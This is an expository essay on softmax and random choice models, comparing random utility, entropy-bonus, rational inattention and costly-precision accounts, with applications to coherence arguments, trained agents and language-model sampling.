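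An engineer could build a policy of Gul and Pesendorfer's kind by adding the shocks to the utilities of outcomes before taking expectations. With independent Gumbel shocks, its choices between sure outcomes would follow the softmax rule exactly, as the robot's do. It would differ from the robot only in choices that involve lotteries. If the two routes led to known outcomes, this policy would book the better one 73.1% of the time with or without the coin flip.

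Buchanan and Foster fitted the same kind of formula as the robot's to language models' investment choices. The expression μ − r(μ² + σ²) is the expected value of x − rx² for a random return x, so they were fitting a softmax rule based on expected utilities. If the formula also held for mixtures of portfolios, the language models' choices would violate linearity.

### Coherent draws that don't add up

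The 60% diner's majority choices formed a cycle although every ranking he drew was transitive. Drawing expected utility functions instead doesn't prevent this. Suppose a chooser draws one of three rankings with equal probability:

- a, b, c
- b, c, a
- c, a, b

Two of the three rankings put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, each with probability ⅔. *Is Complexity the Problem?* connects this pattern with Condorcet's 1785 voting paradox and explains it with three equal-sized groups of people. Each person in those groups is consistent, but a single agent that draws a new ranking for each choice is itself inconsistent.

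Conversely, a chooser can have a consistent majority ranking without fitting any random utility model. In another example from the paper, someone chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c only 60% of the time, perhaps because a and c are hard to compare. The majority ranking is a, b, c. But the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a add up to 2.2, and in any random utility model they add up to at most 2.

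Softmax policies never produce a majority cycle, because their majority choices follow the systematic utilities. This result depends on the softmax rule and doesn't follow from a random utility model's fit alone.

Ok and Tserenjigmid, who gave softmax their top grade, interpret random choice rules only as descriptions of a single chooser. For a number λ between 0 and 1, they call an option acceptable if its probability is at least λ times that of the most probable option on the menu. They then check whether some preference relation, possibly incomplete, accounts for the acceptable options on every menu. They consider all values of λ because no single value is correct.

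With λ = 0.2, the bicycle is unacceptable to the commuter when the train is available, because its probability is 0.135 times the train's. When the alternative is the bus, the factor is 0.368 and the bicycle is acceptable. A single preference relation explains both results. She prefers one option to another if its systematic utility is higher by more than log(1/λ), which is 1.61 here. The same rule works for every λ, so softmax always passes. The three rotating rankings pass only when λ is at most ½. Above that, only the majority winner of each pair is acceptable, and the winners form a cycle.

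However, the top grade is poor evidence of expected utility maximization. The method treats a lottery like any other option, so the robot would still get the top grade despite its bookings. The method also doesn't consistently penalize randomness. Ok and Tserenjigmid's numerical index falls as a chooser makes random errors more often, but rises again once the errors are frequent enough, because the behavior approaches uniform random choice, which also gets the top grade.

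### Populations that follow no ranking

The argument from states of the world assumes that the policy follows a ranking in each state, which can't be established from its choice probabilities. As the diners who switched between chicken and steak showed, a population in which nobody follows a ranking can produce the same probabilities as a population of maximizers. Caliari and Petri also give a formula for the largest share of non-maximizers consistent with a given set of choice probabilities. For the commuter's softmax probabilities, that share is 72.3%.

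To see why, imagine a town that produces the same probabilities, in which each resident has a definite choice for every menu. The train gets 66.5% on the full menu, 73.1% against the bus and 88.1% against the bicycle. Suppose that 33.5% of the residents reject the train only when all three options are available, another 26.9% reject it only when the alternative is the bus, and another 11.9% reject it only when the alternative is the bicycle. No one in these three groups follows a ranking. For example, someone in the first group takes the train over the bus and over the bicycle but rejects it when both are available. The other 27.7% always take the train. No arrangement can make this last group smaller, because the rejections on the three menus add up to 72.3%, so at most 72.3% of the residents can ever reject the train.

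When β rises to 3, the largest possible share of non-maximizers falls to 10%. With three options, that share can be 100% if no option's weight exp(βv) is more than twice any other's. Caliari and Petri prove that, with five options, the choice probabilities of every random utility model are within 4 percentage points of those that a population without any maximizers could produce on every menu. With ten options, the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points.

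The segment sampler is a program that behaves like such a population. For 24.5% of its random numbers, no single ranking fits its choices across all of the commuter's menus, whereas the Gumbel sampler's choices fit one on every draw. So whether a sampler maximizes something in every state depends on its code and cannot be determined from its choice probabilities alone.

### Chance and choice

Pitis defends softmax differently, accepting that a softmax agent violates independence when it chooses. Pitis separates chance, where the environment decides what happens, from choice, where the agent decides, and requires independence only for chance.

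In Pitis's setting, an agent moves from state to state, and each available action has a value q, made up of its immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever follows. The agent's preferences over fixed plans satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and remain consistent over time. Pitis also assumes that the agent averages over the environment's randomness in the usual way when the plan leads to further choices. Four axioms then cover choice itself:

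- Policy IIA: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- Value IIA: an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

With at least three actions and a discount factor below 1, an agent satisfies all of these exactly when, for some β > 0, it follows the softmax rule and values a menu at

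V = (1/β) · log Σ exp(βq), with the sum running over the actions.

This exceeds the average value of the actions it takes by an entropy bonus, a term that rewards spreading probability over options.

The proof starts with Policy IIA. If ψ(d) is the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d, comparing three actions gives ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so the policy is softmax.

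Now let f(p) be the value that a menu loses when we remove an action with probability p. A menu of two actions is worth the value of the first plus the contribution of the second, or the other way round, so

f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)).

With three actions, the total must also be the same whether we add the second or the third action first. One solution is f(p) = −(1/β) · log(1 − p). Pitis shows that it is the only one by considering the difference h between f and this formula. If h had a positive maximum at some p, the equations would require it to have the same value at p(1 − p), which is smaller, and then at smaller and smaller probabilities approaching zero. But removing an action with probability zero changes nothing, so h is zero there. The same argument rules out a negative minimum. Adding up the contributions of all the actions gives the formula for V.

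Removing the bicycle, which the commuter chooses with probability 9.0%, lowers the value of the menu by 0.09. Removing the train, chosen with probability 66.5%, lowers it by 1.09.

A robot that satisfies all of Pitis's axioms still books the better route 62.2% of the time before the coin flip and takes it 73.1% of the time after heads. The values it assigns to plans obey independence, as the axioms require, but the probabilities with which it chooses between plans don't. So Pitis has found a consistent way to combine softmax choice with expected utility for chance events, but has not shown that a softmax policy is an expected utility maximizer.

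The axioms also exclude the ordinary maximizer, which always takes the best action. It satisfies Value IIA, apart from ties, but violates Policy monotonicity because it gives all inferior actions probability zero, however much they differ in value. The theorem therefore can't be a reason to randomize, since it assumes that bad actions get some probability and that worse ones get less.

### Is Value IIA plausible?

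Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. Without it, softmax choice is compatible with several ways of valuing a menu. One is the average of the actions' values under the policy. Another, called mellowmax, divides the sum inside the logarithm by the number of actions.

| Value of the menu (β = 1) | Train, bus, bicycle | Train, bus |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis's formula | 2.41 | 2.31 |
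| Plain average | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| Mellowmax | 1.31 | 1.62 |

The commuter makes the same choices from these menus under all three formulas, but her earlier choices, such as whether to pay for a bicycle, would differ. Under the plain average or mellowmax, the bicycle lowers the value of the menu, because she sometimes takes it when she should have taken the train. Under Pitis's formula, adding any option raises the value of the menu.

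Value IIA excludes the other two formulas, the plain average and mellowmax. When all the actions have the same value, removing one changes neither result. But the removed action had probability ½ if there were two actions and ⅓ if there were three, so the same loss of zero corresponds to different probabilities.

This does not obviously count against the other formulas. If a menu has only a red bus and an otherwise identical blue bus, each has a probability of ½, and Pitis's formula implies that losing the blue bus lowers the menu's value by log 2, or about 0.69. Losing a car lowers it by the same amount if the only alternative is an equally good bus. Most travelers would say that losing the duplicate bus leaves them no worse off. Pitis accepts that IIA is unsuitable for similar actions, and this example shows that the problem affects the value of a menu as well as the choice probabilities.

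The other questionable premise is that choosing has value in itself. Pitis argues that it does because an agent that makes its own choice can still adapt or change course, whereas a lottery imposes an outcome on it. But Pitis concedes that the axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable".

The ability to adapt is valuable to an agent that may learn something before it acts. Ordinary expected utility theory already accounts for this, as it does for the man with the umbrella. The ability's value depends on what the agent might learn, and there is no general reason for that value to match the entropy of the agent's policy. The two do match if the agent observes Gumbel shocks that are real benefits, because the average of the highest total is then Pitis's V plus a constant. In that case the premise depends on the same assumption as the argument from states of the world, that the shocks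 are real benefits.

Pitis suggests that softmax might instead arise from errors in an agent's estimates of its actions' values, since repeated maximization of noisy estimates can produce approximately Gumbel errors. If the commuter's shocks were errors of this kind, they would add nothing to the value she receives. On average, her chosen option would seem to be worth 2.98, but she would actually get 1.58.

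The robot's bookings show how odd the premise can be. Suppose the better route is worth 1, while the worse route and the depot are worth 0. Ignoring discounting, under Pitis's formula choosing after the coin flip has a value of ½ · log(e + 1) ≈ 0.66, and booking in advance has a value of log(√e + 1) ≈ 0.97. The robot therefore prefers to book in advance, even though it then picks the better route less often. It prefers this because it gets the bonus for choosing even when the coin cancels the trip.

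### What coherence theorems imply about random choice

A more general argument might still show that softmax policies are expected utility maximizers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that any agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it maximized expected utility. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems cited for this claim establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with four conditions on preferences and isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is about them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

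Part of the dispute is over what we can infer when an agent sometimes chooses one option and sometimes another. EJT argues that the agent may be indifferent between the options or may have a preferential gap, meaning that it regards neither as at least as good as the other. We can tell these apart by making one option slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

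A softmax policy doesn't behave like an indifferent agent or like one with a gap in its preferences. If it chooses each of two options half the time and one of them improves by 0.01, it chooses that one 50.25% of the time. It responds to every improvement, as an indifferent agent does, but only slightly. Its random choices are therefore not evidence of indifference or of a gap. Its majority choices rank every pair of options, so its departure from expected utility theory is not a failure of completeness.

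EJT also shows that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies by following a rule: never choose an option it likes strictly less than one it turned down earlier. A softmax policy can't keep to this rule if its scores depend only on the options in front of it, because it has some chance of choosing any available option. It may choose the album over the egg plus a dollar, then trade the album for the egg alone.

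Some commenters objected that EJT was attacking a position nobody holds. One pointed out that a very powerful system could violate the axioms in some tiny way that never matters. EJT replied that the target was the weaker claim that every agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

The conclusion about softmax policies is the same whoever is right about this. Yudkowsky's claim is about agents that avoid dominated strategies. Judged by its systematic utilities v, a softmax policy doesn't avoid them, since it sometimes picks a sure outcome that is worse than another. If we count the shocks as part of the outcomes, a Gumbel sampler never picks a worse outcome, and the claim may apply to it. But the utility function it then maximizes is over pairs of outcomes and shocks, so it doesn't follow that the policy maximizes the expected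 value of v.

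## What other theories produce the same softmax probabilities?

The softmax rule also follows from theories in which tastes don't change. In one, the chooser likes variety. In another, she doesn't know what the options are worth, and finding out takes effort. In a third, she knows what she wants, but choosing carefully takes effort and she sometimes makes mistakes. All three can match the Gumbel model's prediction of how often the commuter takes the train, but they differ on why she sometimes cycles and how well off she is when she does.

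### A reward for spreading probability

Suppose the commuter chooses the probabilities themselves and then lets a random device pick her transport. The entropy of a distribution p,

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

measures how widely it spreads probability. It is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n options are equally likely. Now let her choose p to maximize average systematic utility plus entropy divided by β:

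Σ p(a) v(a) + H(p)/β.

Adding a little probability to option a changes this total at the rate v(a) − (log p(a) + 1)/β. At the best distribution, the rate is the same for every option, because otherwise she could gain by moving probability from a lower-rate option to a higher-rate one. So log p(a) equals βv(a) plus a constant, and p(a) is proportional to exp(βv(a)), which is the softmax rule. No option has probability zero, because the rate grows without limit as p(a) approaches zero.

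With β = 1, the commuter's softmax probabilities have an average systematic utility of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83, for a total of 2.41. Always taking the train gives 2 + 0 = 2, and choosing each option a third of the time gives 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. In general, the total for a distribution q is below the maximum by 1/β times the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of q from the softmax distribution p, which is the sum of q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)) over the options a.

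There are no shocks in this account. Her utilities stay the same every morning, and so does her plan, which is to randomize.

### Turning shocks into costs

In the Gumbel model, the average of her highest total is this same maximum, 2.41, plus the constant 0.577. A theorem by Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, explains the match. They were studying players who learn a game while random shocks disturb their payoffs, and wanted to replace the shocks with something easier to analyze.

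Their theorem covers any additive random utility rule on a fixed menu, provided that the shocks have a positive density everywhere, that their distribution doesn't depend on the systematic utilities, and that the choice probabilities change smoothly with those utilities. The shocks may be correlated and need not be Gumbel. For every such rule there is a cost V(p) such that the choice probabilities maximize

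Σ p(a) v(a) − V(p).

The cost is strictly convex, and its slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero.

The proof starts from a symmetry. If the bus improves slightly, the choice switches from train to bus only on mornings when the train was barely ahead. If the train improves by the same amount, the choice switches from bus to train only on mornings when the bus was barely ahead, and there are equally many of those. Under softmax with β = 1, the probability of either switch is 0.665 × 0.245, or about 0.16, per unit of utility.

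Because of this symmetry, the choice probabilities are the slopes of a single function of the utilities, W(v), which is the expected highest total. For instance, raising the train's utility by 0.01 adds 0.01 on the 66.5% of mornings when she takes the train. W is convex, so Hofbauer and Sandholm can apply a standard operation called the Legendre transform:

V(p) = the maximum over v of [Σ p(a) v(a) − W(v)].

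Applying the transform again recovers W as the maximum of Σ p(a) v(a) − V(p), and the distribution p that attains it is the original choice probabilities. For Gumbel shocks, V(p) is −H(p)/β plus a constant, which gives the entropy formula again.

The converse does not hold, so someone who maximizes utility minus a convex cost may not be a random utility maximizer. For example, the cost −Σ log p(a) is convex and has the required infinite slope, but with four or more options, no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices it leads to.

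### Which costs give softmax?

Hofbauer and Sandholm's cost can be different for each menu. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, ask what happens when one cost function c applies to every option on every menu, so that the chooser maximizes

Σ [u(a) p(a) − c(p(a))].

At the optimum, the slope of c at p(a, A) equals u(a) + λ(A), where λ(A) depends only on the menu. Therefore, if a is more probable than b on one menu, it is more probable on every menu that contains both. Likewise, if replacing some options lowers the probability of one option that stays, it lowers the probability of all the others that stay. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, when all probabilities are positive and the data include every menu of two or three options, this model fits if and only if the order of the choice probabilities is consistent with some sum of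 the form u(a) + λ(A). They call this condition Acyclicity.

An equivalent condition, Ordinal IIA, requires that the ratio f(p(a, A))/f(p(b, A)) be the same on every menu A containing a and b, for some increasing function f. Ordinary IIA is the case f(p) = p. Given enough variety in the options, it implies that the cost has the form αp log p + γp + δ. The last two terms don't affect choice, which leaves only the entropy term.

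With a cost other than softmax's, the ratio of two options' probabilities can depend on how many options are on the menu. The logarithmic cost −log p is an example. Suppose one option has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. Under this cost, the better option is 1.62 times as likely as the other on a menu of two, but only 1.10 times as likely as each of the others on a menu of eleven. Under softmax with β = 1, the ratio is 2.72 on both menus. The logarithmic cost therefore suits a chooser who discriminates less between options when the menu is long.

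It can also break a Block–Marschak inequality. In an example from the paper, four options w, x, y and z have utilities −1, 3, 0 and 0. The probability of choosing w is 0.191 when x is the only other option, 0.177 when either y or z is added, and 0.161 when both are added. A random utility model would have to rank y and z above w, and w above x, with probability 0.191 − 0.177 − 0.177 + 0.161, which is slightly negative. Conversely, a random utility model with independent normal shocks can violate Acyclicity, so neither family contains the other, though softmax belongs to both.

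IIA alone doesn't determine how utility enters the formula. On the commuter's menu, the weights 7.39, 2.72 and 1 could come from utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with an exponential rule, or from utilities of 7.39, 2.72 and 1 with a rule that chooses in proportion to utility. Breitmoser (2018) points out in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* that any such conversion from utilities to weights fits equally well. But Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the conversion has to be exponential if the weights depend only on utilities and the choices come from either shocks or a convex cost of the kind in their theorem.

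### Variety or caution?

The entropy term could represent a taste for variety, but Fudenberg and colleagues also derive it from caution. Suppose the commuter knows each option's systematic utility but not the bonus added to it. She plans as if an opponent could see her choice probabilities and then set the bonuses to make her as badly off as possible. The opponent faces a penalty that rises steeply as the bonuses get smaller, so it leaves the larger bonuses on the options she rarely takes.

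For softmax with β = 1, the bonus is −log p(a), which is 0.41 for the train, 1.41 for the bus and 2.41 for the bicycle. Utility plus bonus is 2.41 for every option, so she gains nothing by shifting probability between them. Each bonus equals the option's average shock in the Gumbel model when that option is chosen, minus 0.577, but in this theory the bonus comes from pessimism about the options she neglects.

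Some people randomize on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which a large majority of subjects gave different answers when asked the same question several times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated. They typically explained that they did not know which option was best and did not want to commit to one, which sounds more like caution than a love of variety. In the same experiment, 29% of subjects paid to have a coin decide. Someone whose tastes vary from moment to moment, but who maximizes expected utility each time, would not pay for this, because the option they prefer at that moment is at least as good as the coin flip.

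### Paying for information

The randomness could also come from ignorance. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) describes a chooser who doesn't know what the options are worth. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible payoffs. She may learn anything about them before choosing, but the model subtracts λ from her payoff for each unit by which she expects the entropy of her beliefs to fall. This expected fall is the mutual information between what she learns and the true payoffs, and it is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask. She then chooses the option with the highest expected payoff given what she has learned.

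She needs at most one possible signal for each option, because it would be wasteful to pay to distinguish two signals that lead to the same choice. When the true payoffs are v, the probability that she chooses a is

P(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(v(b)/λ),

where P(a) is how often she chooses a overall, averaged across all the payoffs that her prior allows. If nothing in the prior distinguishes the options, the weights P are equal and cancel out, leaving the softmax rule with β = 1/λ.

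In one of the paper's examples, a traveler knows that exactly one of two buses is fast. The fast bus is worth 1, the slow one 0, and a train ½. The train is never worth taking, so she considers only the buses. If each bus is equally likely to be the fast one and λ = 1, she takes the fast bus 73.1% of the time, exactly as often as a softmax chooser with β = 1 would if only the buses were available. The information she gathers raises her average payoff from 0.5 to 0.73, before subtracting 0.11 for gathering it.

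Suppose the red bus is the fast one on 70% of days. Solving the equations for the weights gives 93.3% for the red bus and 6.7% for the blue one. On days when the blue bus is fast, she takes it only 16.4% of the time. She still gathers just enough information to be 73.1% sure of whichever bus she takes, and since she is already 70% sure of the red one, she rarely learns enough to change her mind. If the red bus were fast on more than 73.1% of days, she would gather no information and always take it.

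A rationally inattentive chooser can also violate regularity, as Matějka and McKay note. The following example applies their formula with λ = 1. An investor can buy a bond worth ½ or a stock worth 1 in a boom and 0 otherwise, and a boom has a probability of one third. Learning about the economy isn't worth the effort, so she always buys the bond. Then a second stock becomes available, worth −5 in a boom and 5 otherwise. With so much at stake, she makes the effort to get a good forecast, and when it points to a boom she buys the first stock. Adding the second stock therefore raises the first one's overall probability from zero to 33%, which no random utility model over the three assets allows.

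Breitmoser objects that Shannon's entropy is only one of many measures of uncertainty, so the exponential form again depends on a choice of function. The objection is fair, although entropy's interpretation as a count of yes-or-no questions makes it better motivated than most such measures. According to *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020), a rationally inattentive chooser with other information costs can reproduce any additive random utility model for one given prior.

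### Paying for precision

In the last account, the commuter knows that the train is best and wants to take it, but doing so reliably takes effort. Any departure from the best option is a mistake that she didn't think worth the effort of preventing. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, subtract a penalty for this effort from the average utility of what she ends up doing, and give axioms for a particular penalty function that leads to the softmax rule.

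One way to write such a cost is to count completely random choice as effortless:

cost = (log n − H(p))/β.

The effort of always taking the train then reduces the commuter's utility by 1.10, to 0.90, while choosing at random takes no effort and gives her 1. With the softmax probabilities, effort reduces her expected utility by 0.27, to 1.31, which is the most she can get. Since log n is the same for every distribution on a given menu, this objective ranks the distributions exactly as the one with the entropy bonus does. But the 9% of mornings when she takes the bicycle are now errors, and their only benefit to her is the effort she saved.

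The two objectives differ between menus of different sizes. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), describes normalizing utility for the number of alternatives as a departure from the usual random utility approach. The log n term in the formula above provides this normalization.

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) prove a similar equivalence for a broader class of imprecise choices. They describe behavior as costly information processing, as a process in the brain and as a choice rule, and show that any behavior that fits one description fits the other two.

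### How to tell the accounts apart

Choice probabilities at fixed stakes don't show which account is true, even if we also observe choices from smaller menus, because all the accounts can produce the softmax rule there too. Pitis treats the agreement between many derivations as evidence that the formula is important. That may be right, but the same agreement makes the formula poor evidence for any one derivation.

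Other observations can distinguish these theories. The table uses β = λ = 1 and the simplest version of each theory, with independent Gumbel shocks for random tastes. In the second test, choosers already know which bus is fast in every theory where learning this takes no effort.

| | Random tastes | Valued variety | Costly information | Costly precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the randomness | Changing tastes | Deliberate spreading | Ignorance | Error |
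| What is good for the chooser | v plus the shock | Average v plus entropy | v minus the cost of learning | v minus effort |
| A coin flip may cancel the trip: probability of booking the better route | 73.1% or 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| The blue bus is fast, but the red one usually is: probability of taking blue | 73.1% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 73.1% |
| A blue bus joins a car and an identical red bus: the car's share | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
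| Value of having the bicycle on the menu | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0 if she knows it is worst | −0.31 |

The first test lowers the stakes by making the trip uncertain, as in the delivery robot's bookings. Random-taste models predict the robot's fall from 73.1% to 62.2% if each booking gets its own shock, but Gul and Pesendorfer's version predicts no fall. Theories that penalize careful choice predict the same fall as the robot's, because choosing carefully is worth less when the trip may not happen. One exception is a version of rational inattention that fixes the amount of attention instead of applying a penalty for each unit. The chooser can't save attention for more important decisions, so she books the better route 73.1% of the time whether or not the trip is certain.

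The clearest way to distinguish costly information from the other theories is to change the prior while keeping the true payoffs the same. Fosgerau and colleagues' equivalence doesn't weaken this test, because it holds for one prior at a time.

Adding a duplicate option is a less effective way to tell these theories apart. A rationally inattentive traveler who knows that two buses are identical ignores one of them and still takes the car half the time. But a random-taste model also predicts 50% if both buses share a shock, and a model of someone who values variety may predict it too, if that person doesn't care about the color of a bus. A result of 50% would refute independent shocks but not random tastes in general.

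We can tell whether a commuter values variety or makes mistakes by observing her choices between menus. Suppose a landlord offers to store her bicycle for a fee worth 0.05 units of utility a morning. If she values variety, Pitis's formula gives the value of her menu, and she accepts because the bicycle adds 0.09, more than the fee. If she makes mistakes because choosing precisely takes effort, the value of her menu is mellowmax, which the bicycle lowers. She refuses the offer and would pay up to 0.31 to have the bicycle removed. In both cases, she chooses from each menu with the same probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues make the general point that choices from menus do not show whether someone prefers a larger or a smaller menu.

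Random tastes and valued variety also imply the same ranking of menus, because the values they assign to each menu differ only by the constant 0.577. We can tell them apart by offering to let a random device choose for her, using her own softmax probabilities. She loses nothing by accepting if she values variety, but if her tastes change, the device's choice doesn't depend on her mood that morning, and her average total falls from 2.98 to 2.15, a loss equal to the entropy of her choices, 0.83.

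All these tests require assumptions about what stays constant when the stakes, the prior or the menu changes. Breitmoser quotes the economist John Rust's view that nobody can decide between competing theories of choice without "ad hoc auxiliary assumptions".

### Reading the objective and the code

If someone built the system, we can examine its code as well as its choices. The sampling code shows whether the program adds Gumbel noise or divides up an interval, and the training code shows whether the developers rewarded entropy.

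The second fact can affect behavior. Suppose an agent can enter a room with one exit worth 1 or a room with two exits worth ½ each. If the developers included an entropy bonus with β = 1 at every step, the second room is worth ½ + log 2 ≈ 1.19, and the agent enters it 55% of the time. If they trained the agent without a bonus and added softmax sampling with β = 1 afterwards, the second room is worth ½, and the agent enters it 38% of the time. Once inside either room, the two agents behave identically. An engineer can tell which design the developers used by reading the objective.

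Language models are first trained to predict text, so their probabilities are estimates of which token comes next, and none of the four accounts describes this well. Developers then often train the model to maximize a reward minus 1/β times the relative entropy from the original model. As Pitis notes, the best policy for this objective has the same form as Matějka and McKay's rule. It gives each response a probability proportional to the original model's probability multiplied by exp(β × reward).

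The resemblance is only partial, because a rationally inattentive chooser's weights have to equal her overall choice frequencies and so change with her prior, whereas developers keep the original model fixed. Weighting by the original model can help with duplicates. Suppose the original model gives half its probability to one idea, split among ten wordings, and half to another idea with a single wording. If all the wordings earn equal rewards, the split between the ideas stays at 50–50, whereas a plain entropy bonus would give the first idea 91%.

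The trained network may not maximize the objective it was trained on. The operator can also change the temperature after training. Sampling at half the usual temperature squares every probability and then rescales them to sum to one. This also squares the factor that comes from the original model's probabilities, so the resulting policy is generally no longer the best one for the training objective at any β.

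Inspecting the code also doesn't show what, if anything, is good for the system. Developers may include an entropy bonus because it helps an agent explore and learn faster. The bonus is then part of the agent's training objective, but that doesn't mean the agent values variety. A designer could write the same line of code while regarding the randomness as a drawback to accept during training and planning to switch it off afterwards.

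## Does an agent lose by its randomness, and would it remove it?

Suppose the designer lets the agent switch off its own randomness. Whether the agent should do so depends on what is good for it. Short calculations, not taken from the literature, compare the commuter's softmax choices at β = 1 with always taking the train.

| What is good for the commuter | Softmax | Always the train | Gain from softmax |
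|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic utility only | 1.575 | 2 | −0.425 |
| Systematic utility plus the shock | 2.985 | 2.577 | +0.408 |
| Systematic utility plus entropy | 2.408 | 2 | +0.408 |

The commuter behaves the same way in all three cases. But if systematic utility is all that counts, she has a reason to change and always take the train. If the shocks are real tastes, or if she values variety, that change would lower her utility by 0.408 a morning.

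Even if only systematic utility counts, she loses at most (log n)/β on average when choosing from n options. Softmax maximizes average utility plus entropy divided by β. Always choosing the best option has zero entropy, so the maximum is at least that option's utility. Softmax's average utility is therefore below the best option's by at most its entropy divided by β, and entropy is at most log n. With three options, the loss is at most 1.10 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 10.

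### Paying for swaps

Small losses can add up if someone sets out to collect them. Suppose an agent owns a red mug, and a trader keeps offering to swap it for an equally good blue one, or back again, for a fee worth 0.1 units of utility. The agent follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and draws fresh shocks at each offer. Keeping its mug is better by 0.1, so it swaps with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.1)), or 47.5%. In 100 offers it pays about 4.75 in fees, and it ends up with a mug just as good as the one it started with. (The figures for the mugs are not taken from the literature either.)

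In systematic utility, the swapping is pure loss. But the agent swapped only when the other mug's total utility was higher by more than the 0.1 fee, so each swap was worth the fee by its tastes at that moment. If the shocks count, the agent gains 0.64 per offer after fees compared with never swapping, because it can nearly always hold the mug it currently likes more.

The trader can earn more by raising his fee f to about 1.28, which maximizes his average revenue per offer, f/(1 + exp(f)). The agent then swaps only 21.8% of the time but pays about 27.8 per 100 offers. At inverse temperature β, the best fee and the revenue are both divided by β. The trader can also list the same swap several times. Softmax gives each copy its own shock, so with nine copies at a fee of 0.1, the agent accepts one of them 89% of the time.

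The diner in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* pays because his preferences are circular. The agent with the mugs has no circular preferences, and it refuses each swap more often than it accepts. The trader still profits because he loses nothing when the agent refuses and can repeat the offer.

### Shocks that last

If the agent instead draws one shock for each mug and keeps both forever, it swaps at most once. It swaps if it likes the other mug better by more than 0.1, and then has no reason to swap back. It pays 0.0475 on average, however many offers the trader makes.

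In an intermediate case, the agent's tastes stay the same from one offer to the next with probability α, and otherwise it draws new ones. It can swap only at the first offer or after a new draw, so in 100 offers it makes 0.475 × (1 + 99(1 − α)) swaps on average. If α is 0.9, it makes about 5 swaps and pays 0.52 on average.

The shocks protect the agent only if they belong to the mugs. Suppose they belong to the actions "keep" and "swap" instead, and again last forever. With probability 47.5%, the shock to "swap" is large enough that the agent accepts all 100 offers and pays 10. Otherwise it never swaps. On average it pays 4.75, the same as with fresh shocks. A programmer who reuses the same random numbers at every offer could produce either result, depending on whether the code assigns them to the mugs or to the actions.

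Even if the shocks are real tastes, a swap is worth the fee only if the agent enjoys the mug before its tastes change. Suppose it draws fresh shocks at each offer but drinks from the mug only after the last one. The first 99 offers then cost it 4.70 in fees and bring it nothing. The last offer is worth 0.64, so the agent ends up 4.06 worse off than if it had never swapped. An agent that planned ahead would refuse the first 99 offers.

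### Planning with future shocks

The standard model of an agent that plans ahead while its utilities fluctuate comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). The paper models how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. If mileage were all that mattered, the best plan would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but he replaced them at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300.

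Economists usually dealt with such variation by working out the optimal plan and then adding a random error to its predictions. Rust objects that this is inconsistent, since the theory assumes that Zurcher follows the optimal plan and the error implies that he randomly departs from it. Rust makes the shocks part of the plan instead. Each month, Zurcher sees a shock to the utility of each action, which the analyst doesn't see, and he knows that there will be new shocks in later months. If x is the mileage, i is the action and δ is the discount factor, the value of his position is

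V(x, ε) = max over i of [u(x, i) + ε(i) + δ · EV(x, i)],

where EV(x, i) is the average value of next month's position. With independent Gumbel shocks centered at zero, he chooses i with probability proportional to exp(u(x, i) + δ · EV(x, i)), and

EV(x, i) = average over next month's mileage y of log Σ exp(u(y, j) + δ · EV(y, j)).

This is the softmax rule with the value of the future added to each action's utility, and the logarithm is the expected-maximum formula again. To derive this rule, Rust has to assume that this month's shocks carry no information about next month's shocks beyond what the mileage does. He admits that this is a strong assumption.

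Suppose, with invented figures, that running an old engine costs 1 this month and replacing it costs 3. Next month, which is the last, running the old engine will cost 4, running a new one will cost nothing, and a replacement will again cost 3. If Zurcher considered only this month, he would replace the engine 11.9% of the time. By the formula, next month is worth −2.69 if he starts it with the old engine and 0.05 if he starts it with a new one. Without discounting, he therefore replaces the engine this month 67.6% of the time.

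Pitis's agent, which gets an entropy bonus for choosing, values its future in the same way, so any odd result of Rust's formula also applies to agents trained with such a bonus.

### What earlier choices reveal

When tastes last, an observer can learn about them from earlier choices. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) works out which sequences of choices a random utility model allows if tastes may persist in any pattern. In one of its examples, 30% of parents at an elementary school with its own after-school program choose a more expensive private center. At another school, which has no such program, only 20% do. The center is more popular on the longer menu, but this need not violate regularity, because the parents chose the schools and the two groups may have different tastes. The conditions from the static theory have to hold only among people who made the same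 earlier choices from the same menus.

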